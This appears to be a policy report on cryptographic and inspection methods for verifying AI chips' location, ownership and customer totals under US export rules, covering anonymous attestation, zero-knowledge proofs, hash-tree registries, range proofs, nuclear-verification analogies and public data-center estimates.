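A group signature lets a landmark confirm that a reply came from a chip in a group without learning which one. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991. A manager, probably the chipmaker, gives each chip a different secret credential and publishes one public key for the whole group. The manager also holds a special key that can identify the signer afterward. An investigator would want this key to identify the chip behind a suspicious reply, but a competing operator would want someone other than the chipmaker to hold it.

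Direct anonymous attestation does away with that key. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published the method in 2004 for the trusted platform module, a small security component now found in most computers. The module obtains a credential once, then gives a zero-knowledge proof each time it has to authenticate itself. The proof shows that the module holds a valid credential but reveals nothing else about it, so even the issuer can't tell which module replied.

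The verifier can optionally supply a label. A module that signs twice under the same label produces the same pseudonym both times, but under a new label it produces a new pseudonym that nobody can connect to the first.

Direct anonymous attestation is well established outside AI chips. The specifications for trusted platform modules include it, and Intel built a related scheme into many of its processors. Intel later moved its server processors to more conventional signatures, partly so that data centers could run their own checks. A server that holds AI chips may well contain a trusted platform module, but the module attests to the server, not to the AI chips installed in it. No chipmaker seems to have announced anonymous attestation for an AI chip.

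Adapting it would require care with timing, because anonymous signatures need more computation than ordinary ones and every additional millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the circle's radius. It would be better for the chip to prove its membership and agree on a temporary key with the landmark before timing starts. The chip could then answer the timed message with a much quicker calculation. The temporary key would need as much protection as the permanent one.

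Anonymity also depends on the size of the group. If one company owned every processor of a certain model in Malaysia, a signature from that model there would identify the company. The chipmaker would need to put many models and customers in one group, and the landmark would still have to discard network addresses.

Unlinkable tokens separate the location check from the report to the government. After a successful check, the landmark signs a token without seeing its contents (a blind signature). The operator later gives the token to BIS, which can confirm that a landmark signed it. Even if BIS and the landmark compared records, they couldn't match the token to a particular check, provided that many chips received tokens in the same period. Apple and Cloudflare already use such tokens to let people show websites that they are not bots.

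An operator with 500 chips could submit 500 tokens a month, each showing that a chip had passed a location check. But because the tokens would contain no information about their owners, operators could pass them to each other. BIS would know that 500 checks had succeeded, but not whether this operator's chips had passed them. This scheme is still an idea for AI chips, although much of the software exists.

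### Zero-knowledge proofs of position

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the position itself. The operator first makes a commitment to the chip's coordinates (x, y), which fixes them without revealing them. It then proves that the hidden coordinates satisfy a test. For a permitted circle of radius r around the point (a, b), the test is

(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ r²

For an area with straight sides and no inward corners, testing whether a chip is inside takes one simple inequality per side. A real border is more complicated, but a program can divide the country into small cells and prove that the chip is in one of them. The verifier learns only that the chip is in the country.

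Ernstberger and colleagues built and timed proofs of this kind in *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (2024). Geographic calculations involve decimals, which zero-knowledge systems handle inefficiently, so they devoted much of their work to reducing the computation this arithmetic requires. In their test application, one person could prove in 0.26 seconds whether she was near another. The other person could check the distances of about 470 people per second.

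That is fast enough for a weekly report. It is far too slow for the timed reply, because with a delay of 0.26 seconds the chip could be up to 39,000 kilometers away, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart. The operator would have to produce the proof after the timed reply.

The larger difficulty is that the proof concerns the coordinates in the commitment, which could be false unless something verifies them first. A satellite receiver might do this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite services with authenticated signals could provide unusually accurate locations for chips near restricted borders, but operators would have to install antennas and might need a secure clock near each chip. Such a receiver could locate the building, so a zero-knowledge proof that disclosed only the region would hide a good deal of detail.

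There is much less to hide when pings are used to check location. The landmarks already know the delays, and a landmark's signed yes reveals as little to BIS as a proof would. A proof would help more if the landmarks gave their signed measurements only to the operator. The operator could then prove to BIS that the measurements rule out a location in China, without showing which landmarks replied or how quickly. Nobody appears to have built this for AI chips, and it may not be worth building because a landmark's signed yes or no is good enough.

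### Missing and duplicated chips

These methods depend on the chip responding, the response coming straight from it, and nobody else having its key. Any of these conditions can fail. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't respond, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the check would miss diversion between export and installation. Smugglers may also relay signals to make a chip seem closer than it is. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-secured landmarks and repeating the measurements.

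A slow reply only widens the area where the chip could be. If a measurement can't rule out a restricted country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the chip is there. A smuggler would then gain nothing by delaying replies, but an honest operator with a poor connection would also fail the check and have to give up more information to clear itself, for example by letting inspectors in. The same researchers list the rate of false alarms as an open problem.

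Stolen keys are more serious because the timing would still look right. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself and is small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that keys will stay secret when an adversary physically has the chip. They propose recognizing each processor by its physical characteristics instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Their method would make impersonation harder, but it works by recognizing the individual chip, which anonymous attestation is meant to prevent.

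Anonymity makes both missing chips and copied keys harder to notice. Suppose an operator should have 500 chips. If every reply identifies its chip, the verifier can see which chips did not answer. If someone copies a key, the same identity may appear in two distant places within an hour. With fully anonymous replies, the verifier sees only 500 valid answers, which could come from 500 chips or from 499 chips, one of which answered twice.

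The labels in direct anonymous attestation recover some of this. If all landmarks used the same label for a week, each chip would have one pseudonym that week. The verifier could count the pseudonyms and would notice if the same one appeared in both Singapore and Frankfurt. Changing the label each week would prevent anyone from following a chip over the years. The verifier could see that one of 500 chips was missing, but would need the operator's inventory or a visit to find out which.

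Most proposals for stronger enforcement call for disclosing more than a region. To counter evasion, Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry with a registered location for each chip, as well as dense landmark networks near high-risk countries. Such a registry is of little use if the replies don't identify the chips. As a compromise, operators could keep the identities and give the government only the counts, unless a count was too low. The government would then have to trust each operator's inventory or find a way to check it without reading it.

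### Costs and readiness

The basic check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The landmark range probably comes from an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports as 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Spread over a million chips, the high end of the landmark estimate comes to $12.50 per chip per year.

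A summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 report that Avellar and Grunewald cite for their figures, gives a much lower total of likely less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that estimate assumes "several dozen" landmarks. Even 36 servers at $25,000 a year each would cost $900,000 a year, so the lower total must assume cheaper servers. Mulligan mentions renting servers from cloud companies, which might explain part of the difference.

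*Tracking AI Chips* (Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, CSET, September 2026) assesses chip tracking on viability, cost-effectiveness, implementation requirements and value for enforcement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the report, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two years of the most expensive landmark network would have cost about $55 for each of those chips, so the cost of the servers is a weak reason to reject the location check.

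The cost estimates cover firmware and landmarks, but not a chip registry, the investigation of failed checks or any of the anonymous methods. Operators would also spend staff time explaining failures.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype for Nvidia's H100 as a rudimentary version of the basic ping, so it isn't evidence that any of the anonymous methods would work.

Predictions of how long deployment would take vary more than the cost estimates. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, along with the objection that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. Avellar and Grunewald expect about one year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years, counting from mid-2025. Much of the disagreement is probably because the estimates assume different designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of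 AI Compute* describes software checks as feasible in the near term but says that hardware versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

The first software version could include a yes-or-no report. Anonymous attestation would need at least new firmware and credentials, and a chip would need new hardware to measure its own location reliably. The first mandated checks will therefore very probably identify each chip to the landmark.

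### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

Even so, a ping requires less of an operator than most of the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by the access it requires and how well it would catch violations. The table adds what the operator has to show and whether the method suits a data center with no internet access.

| Method | Access required | Effectiveness | What the operator shows | Without internet access |
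|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Not invasive | High | Device identity, network address, region | No |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium | A continuing view of the equipment | Only with a separate video link |
| Video walkthrough | Relatively invasive | Medium | Any room, rack or serial number the auditor asks to see | Only with a separate video link |
| Random chip returns | Relatively invasive | High | Serial numbers and ownership, plus the chip itself | Yes |
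| On-site inspection | Invasive | High | The building, inventory, rack map and staff | Yes |

The ratings are judgments, not test results, and one or two look generous. Avellar and Grunewald apply "not invasive" to methods that rely on public or already reported information, but a ping produces new information. They also count fixed cameras as intrusive only during setup, although the cameras keep recording. The overall order still seems right. An on-site inspection also leaves a lasting record, because inspectors would upload photographs of the equipment and inventory to a BIS database.

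Precautions against fraud make video more intrusive. AI-generated footage could show a compliant data center that doesn't exist, so Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. The requests are meant to be impossible to prepare for, but this also means the operator can't protect a client's privacy by covering its equipment beforehand.

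In a random return, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Disruption should be slight, since data centers already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare.

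A few random requests can reveal that some of an operator's chips are missing. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least one of them is roughly 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a tenth of the chips gone, 22 requests would include a missing chip about 90 percent of the time. With all of them gone, one request would be enough. But BIS can choose serial numbers at random only if it has a central registry of chips and their owners. The method therefore spares operators a visit but requires creating the record that many of them fear most.

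Data centers without internet access have the fewest options. Some operators disconnect their systems to protect AI models or government work, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether ping-based checks can work with such isolation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill accommodates these sites by allowing periodic on-site audits. Audits keep the network closed but bring inspectors into the building, so operators with the strictest security would face the most intrusive check. Returning randomly chosen chips might suit some of them better, if their security rules allow chips that have handled secret data to leave the building.

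## Proving ownership and customer facts without opening the records

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several registries of the kind that random chip returns would need. Most are ordinary databases that the custodian can read. Cryptography can hide the entries and still prove facts about them, for example that a chip is in the registry or that a data center's Chinese customers stay below the November rule's threshold. As with proofs of location, someone still has to check that the hidden record is true.

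### The plain registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the basic version, a directory of chip owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so a group of governments could count the chips as they were made. Each company that handled a chip would be responsible for it until the next one took over. When the chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its unique ID under that owner's name. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would pick chips at random to check that the listed owner still had them.

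Shavit wanted the directory to help enforce rules on AI training, and his design carefully protected developers' training data. Developers would give inspectors only hashes of their training records (short codes computed from the data) and would open the records only on a "trusted cluster", a set of disconnected computers that both sides trust. But the directory itself is a plain list, so whoever keeps it can see how many chips each owner has.

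Later proposals differ mainly in who can read the list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would log every transfer of a state-of-the-art chip, but governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give an international body production volumes, specifications and sales records, which inspectors would compare with factory logs and customs papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to put chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can change unnoticed. However, copying the record to many parties does not keep it confidential.

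Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated an American chip registry, thought registering new chips would be fairly easy because two or three American companies sell nearly all of them. Reporting later transfers between two foreign companies would be much harder because it would require a drastic expansion of American rules on foreign-made products. The group also expected allies to object to the surveillance. Hiding the registry entries might soften that objection.

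### Encrypting the entries

The smallest change to the plain registry is to encrypt each entry and divide the key among several custodians. BIS, a trustee for the chipmakers and the government of the country where the chips are could each hold a share, with any two shares enough to open an entry. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To divide a key K, choose a random number a and draw the line

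y = K + a × x

The custodians receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. If K is 7 and a is 5, their shares are 12, 17 and 22. Any two points fix the line and so give its height at x = 0, which is the key. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so one custodian alone learns nothing. (A real system does the arithmetic with remainders of very large numbers.)

*The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014) proposes this arrangement for institutions that each store a copy of an encrypted file. A thief who took one institution's copy could not read it without enough shares of the key.

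If two custodians combine their shares to rebuild the key, either could keep it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each custodian do part of the decryption with its own share, so nobody ever holds the whole key. *Privacy-preserving server-supported decryption* (2024) points out that a server helping with ordinary threshold decryption still learns how often each record is opened, and describes a version that hides this. In a chip registry, a custodian who knew how often each record was opened could learn which companies were under investigation.

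Divided keys protect the registry against a hacker or one dishonest official. But the custodians would normally have to open and read the whole entry to answer even a simple question, such as whether a chip belongs to a German company.

### Commitments in a hash tree

An operator can instead keep its own records and give BIS only a commitment to them. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code, often 32 bytes long. Nobody can feasibly find two sets of data with the same code. For each chip, the operator hashes the serial number, owner, location and current customer together with a long random number. The random number prevents a rival from hashing every plausible combination of owner and customer to see which code matches.

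A hash tree combines all these codes into one. The operator hashes the chips' codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one code, the root, remains. BIS receives only the root. A tree for 100,000 chips needs 17 levels, because 2¹⁶ is only 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

To show later that a chip is in the tree, the operator reveals that chip's entry and one neighboring code at each level. BIS repeats the hashing up to the top and checks that the result matches the root it already has. Besides the entry, the operator sends 17 codes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total, which reveal nothing about what the other 99,999 entries contain.

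The root helps enforcement mainly by stopping an operator from rewriting its records. If investigators find a processor in Shenzhen, the operator has to open an entry that it fixed before it knew which chip they would find. The operator has to publish the root because it could otherwise give different roots to different verifiers. The technology is mature, since web browsers already rely on public logs built from hash trees to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

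#### The North Korean escrow

The closest design to a private chip registry is a cryptographic escrow developed for nuclear arms control. Glaser and Philippe explored it for limits on warhead numbers in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten then worked it out for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites before making concessions, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if talks collapsed.

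The proposed escrow lays a grid over North Korea, with points about a mile apart. Each of the 151,200 points has its own place in a hash tree of 18 levels. Only 100 to 200 of these places would contain a commitment to a site, and the rest would contain a commitment recording that there is no site. North Korea would hand over the tree's root at the start and reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed.

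Because every location has a fixed place in the tree, North Korea could also prove that a location was not on its list. If the United States suspected a secret site, it would send North Korea the coordinates. North Korea would then have to prove that it had declared the site or let inspectors in to verify that nothing forbidden was happening there.

Each entry also has an outer layer, which gives the facility's type and status, and an inner layer, which gives the numbers of warheads and missiles. The outer layer includes a hash of the inner one, so North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one shortly before an inspection. A random number from the inspectors shows that the commitment is new, and each period's signed commitment can include a hash of the previous one, so that any later change to the history would be detectable.

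Most of this would work for chips. If every serial number had its own place in one shared tree, two companies couldn't both claim the same chip. The outer layer could give the country, and the inner layer the building, owner and customer. An operator could then show that a chip was in Malaysia and keep the rest hidden until BIS had a reason to ask. But Philippe and colleagues illustrated the escrow with a hypothetical storage site, and no government is known to have used it.

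### Revealing one fact about a customer

A hash tree can commit an operator to what it claims about a customer's ownership, but BIS still has to trust the operator that the claim is true. A credential adds a third party's signature. Suppose an auditor checks a cloud customer and signs a record of its name, registration number, headquarters, ultimate parent and parent's country. With an ordinary signature, the customer has to show the whole record, because the signature covers all of it.

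For selective disclosure, the auditor hashes each field separately with its own random number and signs the list of hashes. The customer can then reveal only "country of ultimate parent: Germany" and the matching random number. The verifier hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list, learning nothing about the other fields. Digital driving licenses use a similar method to show that somebody is over 18 without giving a name.

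In this simple version, the signed list looks the same every time, so two verifiers who compared their copies could tell they had dealt with the same customer. More advanced signatures avoid this by letting the customer prove in zero knowledge that it has a signed record.

The customer can also prove that its parent is not in a restricted country without revealing which country the parent is in. That could matter a great deal to a company from a small country. If only one Icelandic company rents AI chips in Malaysia, disclosing "Iceland" identifies it.

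The data center already knows whom it bills, so credentials would mainly protect customers' privacy from the data center's supplier, which could receive proofs instead of screening files.

### Matching customers against a secret list

Exporters also check buyers against the Entity List, BIS's roster of foreign companies that face special license requirements. That list is public, so a data center can download it and screen its customers without naming them to anyone. Private matching is useful when both lists are secret, for instance if BIS wanted to look for suspected smugglers that it had not yet listed. A common method has three steps:

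1. BIS converts each suspect's company registration number into an element of a large mathematical group, raises it to a secret power b and sends the results to the data center.
2. The data center raises each result to its own secret power a and returns them in the same order. It also sends its customers' registration numbers, converted in the same way and raised to the power a, in shuffled order.
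3. BIS raises the customers' values to the power b and looks for matches with the values that came back.

The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference. If H(x) is the converted registration number of company x, then

(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

A company on both BIS's suspect list and the data center's customer list produces the same value twice, while the other values look random. BIS learns which suspects rent from the data center and how many customers it has. The data center learns only how many suspects BIS is looking for.

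That secrecy could hide abuse, because BIS could put a human rights group on its list without the data center knowing. To prevent this, an independent body would have to approve the list beforehand. The data center could also leave a customer out.

Even if the lists are honest, matching against them catches only companies that somebody already suspects. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while officials can take years to list it.

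### Proving that a total is below the threshold

The November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, applies to a total, and some commitments can be added up without opening them. In a scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991, a commitment to a value v is

C = gᵛ × hʳ

where r is a random number that the operator keeps secret. The letters g and h stand for public elements of a large mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. Because r is random, C reveals nothing about v. Because nobody knows how g and h are related, the operator can't later find a different value that fits the same C. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values:

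C₁ × C₂ = g^(v₁ + v₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

An imaginary data center has 2,500 H100s, or about 39,500,000 TPP. The operator knows everything in this table, none of which the supplier sees.

| Use of the chips | TPP supplied | TPP counted toward the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| German carmaker | 20,000,000 | 0 |
| Malaysian bank | 4,000,000 | 0 |
| Software company with a Chinese parent | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
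| Game studio with a parent in Macau | 3,500,000 | 3,500,000 |
| Unused | 6,000,000 | 0 |
| Total | 39,500,000 | 9,500,000 |

For each customer, the operator commits to the amount supplied and, separately, to the amount counted. The two must be equal unless the customer has a credential showing that its parent company is unrestricted, in which case the counted amount can be zero. The operator proves in zero knowledge that it has followed this rule, so the supplier can't tell which customers are Chinese. The operator can also add a few imaginary customers with zero TPP to hide how many real ones it has.

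The supplier multiplies the commitments to the counted amounts, which gives it a commitment to their total, T. Dividing g^12,000,000 by that commitment produces a new commitment to the remaining room under the threshold:

d = 12,000,000 − T

Here d is 2,500,000, though the supplier doesn't see the figure. The operator only has to prove that d isn't negative. It uses a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two limits. The simplest kind writes d in binary:

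d = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2²³b₂₃

The operator commits to each of the 24 binary digits of d and proves that each one is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. The supplier combines these commitments, weighted by place value, and checks that the result matches the commitment to d. Twenty-four digits can express any whole number from 0 to 16,777,215, which covers every permitted value.

If the game studio doubles its order, T rises to 13,000,000 and d becomes −1,000,000. Arithmetic in the group wraps around like a clock, so −1,000,000 becomes a positive number, typically more than 70 digits long. A number that large can't be written in 24 binary digits, so the operator can't complete the proof.

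Each customer's amount also needs a range proof. Otherwise, a cheating operator could invent a customer with −5,000,000 TPP to bring the total back down.

The cryptocurrency Monero already uses range proofs to hide payment amounts while showing that nobody has created money. Modern range proofs are smaller than a kilobyte, so a data center with a few hundred customers could produce them easily.

Adding commitments also works for linked data centers, which the rule counts as one. Two operators could combine their totals without showing each other their customers, but one would have to tell the other its total so that someone could make the final proof.

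The plain alternative is an audit of how much capacity a cloud company supplies to its customers, which Avellar and Grunewald call a compute provisioning audit. They rate it as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. The range proof would give a supplier much the same answer without any names. But the operator still provides the numbers, and one that would lie in a signed letter could also commit to false figures. The commitments make lying riskier, because the operator has to choose a false figure for each customer in advance and can't change it when an auditor opens one of them. BIS would also have to accept the proof in place of the customer checks it now expects suppliers to keep.

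### What the warhead experiments demonstrated

Nobody appears to have built a registry of this kind for AI chips. Even an ordinary chip registry exists only in pieces, such as companies' own inventories and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registries as feasible in the near term. The best experimental evidence that an owner can prove something to a distrustful inspector without revealing secrets comes from work on nuclear warheads.

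Before a country dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to know that it is real, but the country can't show them the design. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine (*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*).

Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the counts match, the bags held the same number. Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags because he never knew how many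 were already in those buckets. Alice could cheat only by guessing in advance which pair Bob would leave uncounted.

In the real version, the buckets are detectors and the marbles are neutrons that have passed through the warhead. The owner secretly preloads pairs of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which detector to use on which object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

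The 2012 results came from computer simulations. In one, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The three researchers' better-known *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then demonstrated the method physically in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using detectors without electronics to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

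*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with a different method, which hides the object behind a secret filter so that inspectors can learn at most the combined mass and makeup of the two. But according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, decades of research have not yet produced a fully worked-out optimal protocol.

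A chip registry would be easier to build in one respect, because its records are already digital. But the warhead method depends on the reference object, and inspectors who accepted a fake reference would also accept every identical fake. An ownership credential has the same weakness, because if the auditor signed a false record, every proof based on it would still be mathematically valid.

### Leaving the comparison to secure hardware

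Confidential computing could replace much of this mathematics with a trusted processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how several parties can share encrypted data that only a specific program can access. A data center could load its customer list, BIS could load its list of suspects, and the program would report only whether there were matches and whether the total was under the threshold.

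Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the technology. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential AI safety evaluations. The pilot didn't involve customer records, but it is better evidence of readiness than most of the designs here have.

Everyone has to trust the processor, though. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware usually isn't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. If the program ran in the data center, a dishonest operator might tamper with the result. If it ran at BIS, the operator might fear that officials would extract its customer list. Shavit's trusted cluster would avoid both problems by using neutral machines, but the two sides would have to agree on them and keep them secure.

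Other proposals would build the reporting into AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could report how much computing someone had done without exposing the code or data, using components such as secure meters and counters that can't run backward. FlexHEG, the proposed tamper-resistant processor, would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, after which owners could add it to existing chips.

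A simpler method is enough for the November rule. TPP can be calculated from a record of which chips each customer has rented, because it doesn't depend on how busy a chip is. That record also reveals less than a meter reading.

### Undeclared chips and hidden customers

These proofs cover only what an operator has declared. An operator with 10,000 registered chips and 2,000 unregistered ones can prove facts about the 10,000 without disclosing the 2,000. The nuclear record suggests that this is a serious problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which has had no known major failures since.

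Smuggled chips are easier to account for than secret reactors because almost all of them start out on a chipmaker's books. If the chipmaker committed to every serial number it shipped, a buyer's failure to register its chips would be detectable. A buyer who registered chips and then sold them to China would risk being asked to show them. If 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips were missing, about 230 random requests would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Shavit assumes that an inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could check 230 in about three months.

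BIS could use a public source of random numbers to choose the chips, so that no company could claim to have been singled out. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests choosing missile silos this way. The country would then expose the chosen silos to satellite view to show that they are empty.

The main gap is older chips. When Shavit wrote in 2023, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a developer could combine registered chips with older unregistered ones to exceed a limit unnoticed. The gap should shrink as old chips lose value, but that will take years.

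Hidden customers are a harder problem because there are no factory records to check them against. The operator could at least prove that the total processing performance (TPP) assigned to its customers, plus its unused TPP, equals the TPP of all its registered chips. To hide a Chinese client, it would then have to list the client's chips as unused or under someone else's name.

In the example above, the 6,000,000 TPP listed as unused could hide a violation. If a Chinese company were secretly using those chips, the true restricted total would be 15,500,000. An auditor could catch this by checking how busy the chips are, but utilization is among the most sensitive data that Fleet Intelligence collects. The operator can keep its customers' names out of the proof, but it may have to show an auditor utilization data, which is nearly as valuable, before anyone can rely on the total.

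### Who vouches for the owner

Credentials shift the work of uncovering hidden owners to the issuer. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An issuer that checked only the registration papers would have certified the buyer as Malaysian.

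Zero-knowledge proofs could make such a case harder to spot. An official reading the full record might notice that the company was three weeks old or shared an address with a known smuggler, but a proof about the parent's country would hide both facts. A shell company that rented modest amounts of computing from six data centers would also look harmless in each data center's proofs.

The issuer can look for these signs itself. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for concealed links to restricted companies, though they rate such checks as only moderately effective. They also point out that checks before export don't provide continuing monitoring. A credential could therefore expire after a few months. It could also include the company's founding date, so that a customer could prove it was at least two years old without giving its name. Data centers could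 use private matching to find shared customers.

But customers would prefer a lenient issuer, and they would probably pay for the credential. BIS would need to accredit issuers and punish careless ones. Until it does, a supplier would have little reason to trust a credential more than the data center's own screening.

As with anonymous location checks, these designs can hide less when there are few buyers. Changes to the registry can also reveal information. If an operator's root changed the day after news of a large delivery, a competitor could guess that the operator had received it. Updating every root on the same day each month would prevent that, but it wouldn't make an operator anonymous in a market with only two or three large ones.

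### Opening a suspicious entry

BIS is unlikely to accept a registry that investigators can never open. The simplest solution is for operators to keep their own records and open an entry on request. Investigators can then use the root to check whether the entry is the one the operator originally committed to. Shavit suggests treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Honest operators would not have to deposit anything with the government. However, a request warns a suspect that investigators are interested, and a smuggler can claim to have lost the files.

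A covert investigation would need copies of the records held elsewhere. The operator could encrypt each entry separately and deposit the copies with custodians who held shares of the key. It would also have to prove in zero knowledge that each encrypted copy matched the entry in the hash tree, because otherwise it could deposit meaningless data. If enough custodians agreed, they could decrypt the entry for one chip without opening the rest.

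Custodians who can together open one entry can open all of them, so the deposit brings back some of the risk that the hash tree removed. Legal limits on their power would help. Cryptographers have also proposed making each opening slow, so that an authority could feasibly open a few records but not everyone's. If each opening took one computer a day, ten suspicious entries would take ten days of computing, and all 100,000 would take about 274 years. A government could shorten that by using more computers, but it would have to pay for them. Slow openings would also delay urgent cases.

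## What the records would reveal beyond public knowledge

Hiding registry entries is worthwhile only if they contain something outsiders can't already find out. Outsiders can already find out a lot about the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a free database from a research institute, covers 96 sites and gives the owner, location, power capacity and estimated computing power of the biggest. One of them, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can supply 946 megawatts to its computers and has about the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. The fifth largest by power, DayOne's Nusajaya site, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, one of the five countries where BIS worries most about diversion.

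### What outsiders can already work out

Epoch AI finds sites for that database through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. It estimates each site's size from permits and visible equipment. Large AI buildings give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, where an analyst can count the fans. Epoch uses the number and size of the fans to work out the cooling capacity, and from that the power the computers can draw. Dividing that power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

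Chip counts are harder to estimate at most sites. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An H100 needs about 1,472 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so a site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 68,000 of them. With an error of up to a factor of 1.4, the number could be between 49,000 and 95,000. Epoch also often has to guess the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time. If the site held B200s instead, which need about 2,080 watts each, the central estimate would drop to 48,000.

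The database has large gaps. Epoch estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It may miss many sites smaller than 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of the company's own chips.

A data center can matter for export enforcement and still be much too small for Epoch to notice. The November rule's threshold equals about 760 H100s, which need only 1.1 megawatts. A Malaysian data center could serve restricted-country companies well above that threshold, and Epoch could still miss it.

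Outsiders' knowledge of data centers is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed only 13 sites at launch, all in the United States. Investors can also pay for closer surveillance. SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* advertises weekly satellite images of 886 data center campuses.

Company accounts show much about who owns the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts estimate each customer's share. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. As it prepared to go public, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 250,000 processors at the end of 2024.

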